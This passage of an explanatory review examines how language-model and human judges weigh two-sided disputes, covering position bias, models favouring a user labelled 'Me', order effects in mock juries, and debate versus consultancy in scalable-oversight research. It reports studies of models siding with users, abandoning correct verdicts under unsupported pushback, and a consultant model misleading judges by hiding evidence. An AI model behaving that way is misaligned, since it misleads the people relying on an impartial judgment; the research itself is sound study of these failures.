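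Even the clear cases depend on the assumption that *p* stays the same once the judge has read both arguments. Suttle and Lillis measured *p* without arguments, and two opposed arguments could easily make a judge less sure of its view. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict only 90% of the time after reading both, noise alone would change 18% of its verdicts, which is the share that changed. Rerunning the two-argument prompts in the same order would show how often noise alone changes the verdict.

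The direction of the verdicts is better evidence, because noise favours neither position. Seven of the twenty configurations leaned significantly toward one position, when chance would produce about one. Five of the seven favoured the party presented second. One of these, Magistral, found for the second party in about 60% of runs, even though noise could explain its flip rate. Mistral Small did so in 65%. Model judges in other settings also have position biases, so putting both accounts in one prompt adds a source of error that a one-sided prompt can't have.

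### Separate voices and a biased listener

Lawyers have long claimed that a contest between two advocates protects against a judge's preconceptions. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), and Damaska describes the experiment in detail in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). Students judged a man who claimed self-defence after using force against an attacker in a tavern brawl. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it wasn't. For some students, one person read all fifty, while for others, a "prosecution" and a "defense" presenter each read the half that helped their side.

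According to Diamond and Zeisel (1977), in *Book Review*, the experimenters had biased half of the students beforehand by reading out a series of earlier cases in which such conduct had mostly been unlawful. The other students reached similar verdicts however they heard the facts. Biased students found the man guilty significantly more often when one person presented all the facts. The gap was widest partway through, among those who had so far heard only the damaging facts.

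Everyone in this experiment eventually heard both sides' facts, so the comparison is between hearing them from one presenter and from two. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect partisans to slant their accounts and discount what they say, but assume a lone presenter is balanced and are less wary. If language models do something similar, it matters whether A pastes in B's own message or writes a summary of "both sides", because a summary makes A, who is unreliable, the lone presenter.

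The result has limits even for people. Damaska points out that nobody had established whether the force was lawful, so the students who resisted their bias may have been wrong. The students also took every statement as true, which made the exercise more like hearing closing speeches than weighing evidence. Diamond and Zeisel add that the experiment exaggerated the difference between the two legal systems it was meant to represent, and that college students may not respond as other adults do.

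### Two debaters or one adviser

AI safety researchers made a similar comparison while studying how a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, could supervise a stronger model. They compared debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge can ask that model questions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) mainly used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy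 on all nine. But debate clearly improved on a judge answering unaided only where the debaters had an article that the judge hadn't seen, and even there it was no better than letting the judge read the article.

A quarrel resembles those article tasks because the parties know what happened and the judge doesn't. So the flatmates' text messages about the burn would probably help a chatbot more than two competing descriptions of those messages.

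Debate's win over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is right. The experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues call this a weak baseline. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%, which debate might not match. The baseline is more realistic for quarrels. If one party is right and both are equally likely to consult a chatbot, the user will be in the wrong half the time.

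Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges were then just as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. A lone adviser can mislead a judge by obscuring the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that this caused many of the errors in earlier experiments with human judges. A also obscures relevant evidence by leaving out the promise.

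Later results are less uniform. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared five types of judge on disputed factual claims and found that debate beat consultancy for all five, by up to 19 percentage points. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after showing them arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it near 50%. With only 80 or 90 people in each group, the gap between the two final scores could still be due to chance.

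Model judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading a debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed little, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate, a drop that could be chance, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little. A chatbot has no prior information about who promised what to a landlord, so a second account can add more in a quarrel.

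Carro and colleagues also tried something close to the 1972 experiment, using system prompts to give models a true or a false belief about each topic. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief, accuracy went from 13% to 8% after a debate, but from 11% to 21% after a session with one consultant. Among those with a true belief, a consultant lowered accuracy from 92% to 75%, while debate raised it slightly. For this model, two opposed arguments mostly left the starting belief in place, while a single argument could change it whether it was true or false. The system prompt may have led the model to play a part as much as to hold a belief. Other models also reacted differently, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief went from 4% correct to 20% after a debate.

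## When one of the two parties is the user

Even when both accounts are in the prompt, a question such as "Who's right, me or my flatmate?" reveals which party is the user. Words such as "I" and "Me" that identify the user are first-person labels. Researchers can measure their effect by moving the label from one party to the other without changing the accounts.

### Changing one name to "Me"

Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026), in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, moved the label in real arguments between Wikipedia editors. They used a public collection of discussions in which crowdworkers had marked personal attacks, and kept only those with exactly one attack, which always came in the last message. These discussions had about three speakers on average, and a random guess would have identified the attacker 36% of the time.

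Each prompt contained a conversation and one question about it. In the neutral version, all the speakers kept their usernames. In the others, "Me" replaced one speaker's username in the transcript and in the list of possible answers, while the messages stayed the same. The researchers ran every version with the whole conversation and again without the final message, which removed the attack but kept the argument leading up to it.

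The table gives average results for four models. The figures for the first two questions show how often the models named the annotated attacker, and those for the third show how often they answered yes.

| Question | Final attack | Neutral names | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Visible | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Hidden | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
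| Who made a personal attack? | Visible | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Who made a personal attack? | Hidden | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Does it end in a personal attack? | Visible | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Does it end in a personal attack? | Hidden | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

The models were less likely to blame the attacker when the attacker was labeled "Me", and more likely when someone else was. The gap between the two was 12 points when the attack was visible and 16.5 when it was hidden, so the label mattered more when the models had less evidence. The crowdworkers had marked attacks, not fault, and an attacker may have been provoked. But the conversation was the same under every label, so the change in verdicts still shows side-taking.

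Labelling the attacker "Me" instead of using a username hardly affected whether the models identified an attack. But when they had identified a visible attack, they blamed the attacker 67.7% of the time when the attacker had a username and 57.7% when "Me" marked the attacker as the user.

Farzi and colleagues conclude that the label distorts subjective judgments most. That is only partly convincing, because the yes-or-no question never required the model to name anyone. "Who made a personal attack?" is also a factual question, and there the label lowered scores by 6.5 points, nearly as much as the 8.2 points on blame. The models also differed. Qwen2.5-7B lost 18.2 points on blame and 5.0 on naming the attacker, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 19.6 and 24.1. Llama's losses, at least, seem to come from having to name the user.

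In a two-person conversation, a model that avoids naming "Me" as the attacker can only name the other speaker, so it will look more accurate when "Me" is innocent. Labelling an innocent speaker "Me" raised accuracy on the question of who attacked by 13.1 points in two-person conversations with the attack visible, but the gain had disappeared by six speakers. Farzi and colleagues reasonably say that this isn't better reasoning. In a quarrel between two flatmates, though, it is what side-taking would look like, because a model that avoids blaming the user has to blame the other flatmate.

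Most of the effect came from two of the four models. On blame with the attack visible, Mistral 7B lost 3.1 points when the attacker became "Me", and GPT-4.1 mini lost 2.1, which could be chance. All the models except GPT-4.1 mini are open models with only seven or eight billion parameters. The four models' figures average to a drop of 10.8 points, so the published average of 8.2 may understate the effect.

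Some individual changes were probably noise. Among blame verdicts that matched the annotation under neutral names, 26.8% stopped matching when the attack was visible and the attacker was renamed "Me". But when the attack was hidden, 17.1% of "yes" answers to whether an attack had occurred also changed, even though the overall rate of "yes" stayed almost the same. The average shift is therefore better evidence than the number of changed answers.

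The experiment also lacked a useful control. "Me" is shorter and far more common than a username such as "Joshuaingram", and a model might avoid it as an answer for reasons unrelated to the user. Replacing the same username with "Sam" would have tested this.

### Two full accounts of a quarrel

The 60-dispute experiment in Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* is closer to the flatmates' case. They started each dispute from a set of agreed facts and wrote one paragraph from each party's point of view. The prompt presented these as "my side" and "their side" and asked whether the model would side with "You" or "Them". Each dispute appeared four times, with each party as the user once in each order.

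The model's preference was measured as the natural logarithm of the odds (log odds) that its next word favours a given party. Making party A the user instead of party B raised the log odds for A by an average of 9.34 in GPT-4.1 and 16.10 in Qwen2.5-7B.

These are very large shifts. Suppose GPT-4.1 would be evenly split on a dispute if it didn't know who was asking, and that the label helps either party equally. The label then adds half of 9.34 to the user's log odds:

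odds for the user = e^(9.34 / 2) ≈ 107 to 1

The model would choose the user about 99% of the time, whichever party that was. Real verdicts would change less often, because in some disputes the model prefers one party too strongly for labeling the other as the user to change its choice. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Still, Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so on average but leaned against the user in a minority of them.

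### A bet between the user and a friend

A quarrel rarely has a known right answer, so it is hard to tell a biased verdict from a debatable one. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) therefore used 100 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They presented each question as a bet between the user and a friend, gave both answers, and asked the model who had won. In one example, the friend says that Everest is the tallest mountain and the user says that Kilimanjaro is taller. Only one of them can win, so favouring the user means ruling against the friend.

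A single verdict for the user could reflect the model's knowledge, a bias toward the user, or a bias toward whichever answer came last. To separate these explanations, Ben Natan and Tsur wrote four versions of each bet, with the user right or wrong and speaking first or last. The middle four columns below show how often each model declared the user the winner.

| Model | User right, first | User right, last | User wrong, first | User wrong, last | Lean toward user | Gain from coming last |
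|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.6% | 83.9% | 2.0% | 4.8% | −6.9 | +2.5 |
| Mistral Large | 80.1% | 89.0% | 4.9% | 7.0% | −4.7 | +5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 85.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.0% | 99.0% | 12.5% | 23.9% | +6.1 | +10.7 |

The last two columns, in percentage points, follow from the other four:

lean toward user = average of all four rates − 50

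gain from coming last = average of the two "last" rates − average of the two "first" rates

A judge that always chose the second answer would score 0, 100, 0 and 100 across the four versions, giving a lean toward the user of zero and a gain from coming last of 100 points. A judge that always chose the user would score 100 in every version, giving a lean of 50 points and no gain from coming last. A judge that always chose the correct answer would score zero on both measures.

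Gemini and GPT-4o leaned toward the user, while Claude and Mistral leaned against the user. All four favoured the answer that came last, so the user did best by speaking second. Gemini backed a wrong user 12.5% of the time when the user spoke first and 23.9% when the user spoke last. Ben Natan and Tsur compare this to waves that amplify each other, but the preferences for the user and for the last answer may simply add up. Their design can't distinguish these explanations, because the friend always speaks first when the user speaks last.

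Position also affected some models' judgments when the user had no stake. When the bet was between two of the user's friends, Gemini and Mistral significantly favoured the second friend, while Claude and GPT-4o favoured neither.

The paper's significance tests overstate how certain these results are. Ben Natan and Tsur ran every prompt 50 times with the temperature at zero and counted all 20,000 answers per model as independent observations. At that setting, a repeat mostly reproduces the previous answer, so the evidence is closer to 100 observations per version than to 5,000. On that basis, the standard error of the gap between Gemini's 12.5% and 23.9% is about five points, compared with less than one if the repeats were independent.

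The gap is then about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The same rough calculation still supports Gemini's lean toward the user and Claude's lean against them. Mistral's lean is borderline, and GPT-4o's could easily be chance. Because the same questions appear in every version, the true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller.

It is also unclear which Gemini model produced these results, because the paper's abstract names Gemini 2.5 Pro and its methods section names the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

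### Judging a speaker instead of a statement

Models may also judge people in general more leniently, not only the user. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) tested this with its Conversational Judgment Task, which used 790 TruthfulQA questions and asked five small models about each answer in two ways. One prompt stated that the answer was correct and asked whether that statement was correct. The other showed Speaker 1 asking the question and Speaker 2 giving the same answer, and asked, "Is speaker 2 correct?"

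Three of the models agreed more often when the answer came from a speaker. GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate rose from 60% for true statements to 75% for correct speakers, and from 20% for false statements to 33% for incorrect speakers. Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B changed in the same direction. Llama 3.1 8B agreed less often, and its acceptance rate fell from 31% for true statements to 26% for correct speakers. Llama 3.2 3B showed no significant change.

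Some of the extra agreement that Rabbani and colleagues call sycophantic may have corrected a tendency to accept too few answers. Half of the answers were true, but GPT-4o mini accepted only 40% of all answers when they were presented as statements, compared with 54% when they came from speakers. Mistral's acceptance rate rose from 33% to 48%, and its overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.0%. The criticism fits Gemma better, since its acceptance rate rose from 49% to 60% with no gain in accuracy. The wording may also have contributed to the difference, because "the correct answer is" is a stricter claim than a casual reply.

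Neither speaker was the user, so these results don't show that the judge favors the user. They do show that a judge can change its standard when the question is about a person. A fair comparison therefore needs people on both sides, as in the bet, rather than a user's claim against an unattributed fact.

The user can also object after hearing the verdict. After each correct judgment, Rabbani and colleagues told the model that its answer was incorrect and that it should re-evaluate, but gave no evidence. When the speaker being judged was correct, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 75% to 25%, and Mistral's from 75% to 12%. A user who loses the dispute and complains could have a similar effect, even if the first verdict was impartial.

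### Leaning against the user

In Ben Natan and Tsur's bets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ruled against a correct user 17% of the time but backed a wrong user only 3% of the time. With this bias, users who are right would lose too often just because they were the ones who asked. Someone worried about flattery might still welcome it, since a user whom the model wrongly encourages may refuse to apologise.

Such a judge also fails the test of switching which party asks. In a close dispute, it would tell each flatmate that the other is right. Models do the reverse when each party tells only their own story, and they tell each person that they are not at fault.

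A model can reasonably trust the user somewhat less in some cases, for instance when the user has summarised the other party's account. But in the experiments with bets and disputes, the wording of each position stayed the same whichever party was labelled the user, so the label gave the model no reason to trust either party less.

Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that Claude and Mistral over-compensate when favouring the user would harm someone else, perhaps because human raters rewarded fairness during training. Their evidence is a second pair of prompts, without a bet, in which either the user or a friend answered a question and the user asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" The bias against the user disappeared in these prompts. But they removed the rival answer as well as the loser, so the change could come from showing the model one answer instead of two. A prompt with both answers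 and no bet would help to separate the two explanations.

Instructions can also cause over-correction. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or favour the user for being the one asking, its average shift went from 9.34 toward the user to 5.94 against the user. By the same calculation as before, the user's chance of winning an evenly balanced dispute would fall from about 99% to about 5%. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its lean toward the user but didn't remove it. Qwen still leaned heavily toward the user under all three instructions, so an instruction that over-corrects one model may not correct another enough.

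An average near zero can hide both kinds of error, because a model might favour the user strongly in half of its disputes and oppose the user just as strongly in the rest. Christian and Mazor argue that these biases don't cancel out, because they affect different people. A tester should measure the size of the shift in each dispute as well as the average, and compare that size with how much the model's judgment varies when the same prompt is rerun.

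Farzi and colleagues' results may show a model leaning against the user. When asked who had made a visible attack, Mistral 7B wrongly named "Me" in 21.6% of the prompts where someone else was the attacker, compared with 5.8% for Llama. It also identified the real attacker slightly more often when that person was labeled "Me" (77.8%) than when they had a username (75.3%). Mistral seems more likely to accuse "Me" on this question, though it was slightly more lenient toward "Me" when asked about blame. To confirm this, a tester would need to know how often it accuses the same innocent speakers under their usernames.

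Arguing their own case may also work against people when the model sees only their side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited forum posts, in some cases to push the verdict toward clearing the narrator. After those edits, 1,404 verdicts switched from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 938 switched the other way. Other kinds of edits also moved more verdicts toward blame than away from it, so the attempt at self-defence may not be the cause.

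### Evidence from newer models

The experiments that identified one party as the user all tested models released in 2024 or 2025. Evidence about 2026 models is less direct and mostly concerns cases where a user gives an opinion and no other person stands to lose.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. The researchers presented the same moral position as the model's own earlier judgment, the user's view or another AI's suggestion. GPT-4o adopted the position 90% of the time when it was presented as the model's own and 29% of the time when it was presented as another AI's, with the rate for the user's view in between. These differences were much smaller in five newer models. A model whose judgments depend less on where a claim comes from should be less likely to favour the user in a quarrel, though the experiment didn't test that.

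A model may also defer less to the user because it is reluctant to change its position at all. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it with how often they did so when a source described as reliable endorsed it. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source only 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In a dispute, a model like Opus 5 might resist the user's opinion but also give too little weight to the user's evidence.

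Attempts to reduce sycophancy have the same problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods that make models resist unsupported pressure often make them less responsive to real evidence, even when researchers optimise for both resistance and responsiveness. The two behaviours appear to rely on overlapping parts of the network, to a degree that varies by model and task. The model should keep its verdict if A only complains about losing, but reconsider it if A produces a text message showing that the landlord knew about the burn.

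General sycophancy scores aren't enough to determine how a model treats a user who is a party to a dispute. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Syco-bench, a public benchmark, has a separate test of how much a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument. Results on its four tests correlate only weakly across models, so a model that rarely flatters users may still take their side against someone else.

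## How presentation order affects mock jurors

Even if a judge model ignored who the user was, a prompt with both accounts would still have to put one first. Trials have the same problem, and psychologists have studied it for decades using mock jurors, research participants who decide a simulated or summarised case.

If the content stays the same, the order shouldn't affect the verdict. Suppose A's account multiplies the odds that B owes most of the £600 by four, and B's account divides them by four. A judge who starts at 50% and hears A first goes to 80% (odds of 4:1), then back to 50%. A judge who hears B first goes to 20%, then back to 50%. These updates follow Bayes' rule, which *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) uses as its standard of rationality for legal decisions.

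There is an exception when the order itself is informative. If B reads A's account before replying and doesn't answer one of its claims, a judge can reasonably take that silence as a sign that the claim is true.

### The belief-adjustment model

People often depart from Bayes' rule. The best-known explanation of how they do so is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, a person starts with a belief between 0 and 1 and revises it with each new piece of evidence:

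*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ is the belief after item *k*, *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strong that item seems, *R* is the reference point, and *w*ₖ is the item's weight. When people judge whether a claim is true, *R* is zero, and *s* runs from −1 for the strongest evidence against the claim to +1 for the strongest evidence for it.

The weight depends on what the person already believes. Unfavourable evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one, and favourable evidence adds less to a strong belief than to a weak one, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) summarise in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*. The weight *w*ₖ is α*S*ₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence and β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence, where *S*ₖ₋₁ is the current belief and α and β are the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence. Unfavourable evidence therefore removes a share of the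 belief, and favourable evidence closes a share of the gap between the belief and 1.

Suppose someone starts at 0.5, and each item removes or closes 60% of the available distance:

favourable, then unfavourable: 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, then 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32

unfavourable, then favourable: 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68

After one item, this person is at 80% or 20%, the same as the Bayesian judge. The second item would return the Bayesian judge to 50%, but it moves this person past 50%. This happens because evidence against a claim lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and evidence for it raises a weak belief more than a strong one. The result is recency, an advantage for whatever comes last.

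If favourable evidence closes a share *f* of the gap and unfavourable evidence removes a share *u* of the belief, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by *f* × *u* (here 0.36), wherever the belief started. So order should matter most when both sides have strong evidence, and not at all when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports results that fit this. Recency appeared with conflicting evidence and was larger when the items were further apart in strength. Training people on the task didn't eliminate it.

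The model may describe only some people. In a belief-updating experiment by the economist Sarnoff, average beliefs were close to the Bayesian answer, and order affected only a quarter to a third of participants. These participants overreacted to the latest information when it conflicted with what they already believed.

The model also predicts that when *R* is zero, even weak evidence for a claim will raise belief in it slightly, but McKenzie, Lee and Chen found in 2002 that a weak case can lower it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence and leaves a juror less convinced of guilt. They argue that listeners expect advocates to use their best evidence, so a weak argument suggests that the advocate has nothing better. Speaking last may therefore hurt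 an advocate whose case is weak.

### Judging after each item or only at the end

The calculation above assumes that people revise their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency under those conditions, because each new item adjusts a belief that the previous item has just changed. For short, simple tasks with a single judgment at the end, they expected primacy, an advantage for the first item. The first item can set a starting belief, which the person then adjusts only once for all the later items together.

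An early opinion can also cause primacy by changing how people interpret later evidence. In three experiments by Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), people evaluating a single option rated its attributes in a way that favoured their initial leaning. Similarly, someone who has already decided that B is careless may dismiss A's broken promise as B's excuse.

Trials are long and complicated, and Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency effects in such tasks even when people judge only at the end. The reasoning, as Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, is that combining many remembered items at once is hard, so people rely on the ones they encountered most recently.

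Qiao and Lagnado tested the effect of presentation order on 159 people. The case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose convictions for murdering her two sons were quashed on appeal in 2003. Participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence, one set after the other. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set.

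Among people who judged the evidence piece by piece, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. Their verdicts followed the same pattern. Among people who judged whole sets, order had no significant effect on estimates or verdicts. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole. Their final estimates averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

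This is encouraging for joint presentation, where the model gives its verdict only at the end. But with only about 40 people in each order, the whole-set comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Those participants also gave an estimate between the two sets, so they weren't judging only at the end.

The participants also rated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado applied Bayes' rule to these ratings to calculate what each person should have believed next. The piece-by-piece estimates were generally close to these predictions, yet people reached different conclusions in the two orders. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order when the strength of the evidence is fixed, so the order may have changed how strong the evidence seemed.

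Kerstholt and Jackson found something similar in 1998. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports that mock jurors in that experiment who estimated guilt after each piece of evidence always showed recency, giving more weight to later evidence. Those who gave a single estimate at the end showed it only if they had also received background information. Discussing a case midway may have a similar effect to judging it midway. The legal news site JD Supra describes a mock trial in which later evidence influenced the verdict more when jurors had discussed the case partway through.

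### Why mock trials disagree

The timing of the judgment doesn't explain all the disagreement between studies. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side presented first and whether the arguments went from weak to strong or from strong to weak. They found a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions. Costabile and Klein (2005) had either the first or the last witness give a critical piece of incriminating evidence. More mock jurors convicted when the last witness gave it, whether or not it was admissible, perhaps partly because they remembered it better.

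D. C. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier experiments hadn't simulated courtroom procedure well enough. Pennington's experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony. Guilty verdicts were most common when the strongest witnesses for guilt, and their strongest testimony, came first. This result may be more relevant to how a side should order its own witnesses than to which side should speak first, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the studies that found a recency effect.

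In a 1969 experiment by Stone, mock jurors read one side's case, gave a tentative verdict, then read the other side's case and gave another. Finally, they heard a speech from the prosecution, whichever side had gone first. The case they read first clearly had more influence (primacy), even though judging along the way should have favoured the later one (recency).

An experiment by Insko in 1962 suggests that whether a statement addresses the opposing evidence may matter more than its position. Some statements covered only their own side's case, while others also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. The second statement had an advantage when it alone did this. When participants knew from the start that the case was in dispute, the first statement also had an advantage if it alone did this. In a real quarrel, the second speaker has usually heard the arguments that need answering,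 and might therefore win by giving a better reply, which would look like a recency effect.

The effect of order also varies from person to person. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin and colleagues, mock jurors watched an ambiguous piece of evidence and heard one side's explanation either before or after it. People who enjoy effortful thinking were influenced more when the explanation came before the evidence, while the others were influenced more when it came after.

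Legal training doesn't seem to remove order effects. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and participants rated the suspect's guilt. Ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were higher when the incriminating part came last, by 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. Legal training may reduce the effect, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

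Participants in that study worked through printed booklets at their own pace. They could presumably turn back a page, so forgetting the first part is unlikely to fully explain recency. Wojciechowski and colleagues also found that rating the first part before reading the second pushed the final rating further toward the second. This fits the idea that judging along the way favours whatever comes last.

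### Incriminating evidence first or last

In US federal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence replies, and the prosecution then has a rebuttal, whereas German law gives the defendant the last word. This difference led Engel and colleagues to ask whether ending with one side's case matters, and they ran two online studies that varied the order of the evidence. *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020), which reports this work, later appeared in a journal.

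The mock jurors decided whether an employee named Hans had stolen money from a company safe. Few people knew the access code, a witness was confident of having seen Hans there, and a car of the same uncommon type as his had been at the scene. In his favour, someone had seen him soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in that time. The jurors saw each piece of evidence once, without being able to reread it. They were instructed to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt. About half also had to say, halfway through, which verdict they were leaning toward.

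In the first study, 221 participants read either the incriminating evidence first or the incriminating and exonerating evidence in roughly alternating order. Those who read the incriminating evidence first, and so ended with the exonerating evidence, gave significantly lower estimates of the probability that Hans was guilty. Among people who didn't have to state a leaning, the published regression implies that 27% convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and 37% when the evidence alternated, but the overall difference in verdicts could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21).

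The second study had 332 participants and added a third order, with the exonerating evidence first. The table shows predictions from the researchers' model for participants who stated a leaning.

| Order of evidence | Leaning guilty halfway | Final estimate of guilt | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Alternating | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating first | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

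The regression implies similar conviction rates for people who didn't state a leaning, at about 28%, 41% and 55%. Across all participants, the gap between the two one-sided orders is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0002). The differences from the alternating order are less certain, with *p*-values of 0.07 for incriminating evidence first and 0.03 for exonerating evidence first.

The leanings and verdicts reverse much as they do in the worked example. People who had seen only incriminating evidence by the halfway point were the most likely to lean toward guilty then, but the least likely to convict in the end. Those who had seen only exonerating evidence showed the opposite pattern.

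Engel and colleagues say that people corrected for their early bias, and conclude that courts needn't worry about provisional opinions. But people seem to have overcorrected, because the right amount of correction would have left the groups with similar conviction rates.

Participants also changed their ratings of the evidence to fit their verdicts. These coherence shifts were about the same size in every order, so they don't explain why the last evidence had more influence. Forgetting may have contributed, since participants couldn't go back to the earlier evidence. A language model has the whole prompt available when it decides, so it may not show order effects that come from human memory.

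The recommendation to give the defendant the last word is meant to prevent false convictions, but it may not make verdicts more accurate. Engel and colleagues put the probability of guilt in their version of the case at more than 99.9%. By that standard, ending with the exonerating evidence produced more wrong verdicts.

The belief-adjustment model would predict the intermediate result for alternating evidence. Suppose the judge's belief starts at 0.5 and each side has two pieces of evidence, each of which moves the belief 30% of the remaining distance toward 0 or 1, depending on the side. If each side presents both its pieces together, the belief ends at 0.37 or 0.63, depending on who goes last. If the sides alternate, it ends at 0.43 or 0.57. Alternating roughly halves the gap but can't remove it, because one side still goes last. It also breaks up each side's account, which could be a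 disadvantage if people judge evidence by how well it fits together as a story.

### Human judges of AI debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) seems to show the opposite effect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective mystery, in which one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The models took turns presenting facts, making arguments and giving rebuttals. The participants hadn't read the original mystery, and they chose a side only after reading all six turns. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

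The study mainly aimed to test rhetorical tricks. In most of the debates, one side used unnecessary length, jargon or fallacies, or built its later arguments around its opening facts. These changes shifted judgments toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. That may overstate how well such tricks usually work, because the researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six language models. In the debates without tricks, the apparent order effect was even larger. Participants were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, though only 72 people judged these debates.

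Liu and colleagues describe the speaking order as balanced because the correct side spoke first in two of the four mysteries and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two mysteries where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the other two. But the researchers never ran the same mystery in both orders, so the difference could come from the mysteries themselves. If order made no difference and they had assigned it at random, there would still have been a one-in-six chance that the correct side spoke first in the two mysteries with the highest accuracy. The reported *p*-value of less than 0.001 doesn't reflect this, because it is based on the number of participants and doesn't account for there being only four mysteries.

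Some evidence suggests that the first speakers didn't simply have better arguments. The six language models also judged the four debates without tricks, and they sided with the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. But this evidence is weak, because the models could have had position biases of their own.

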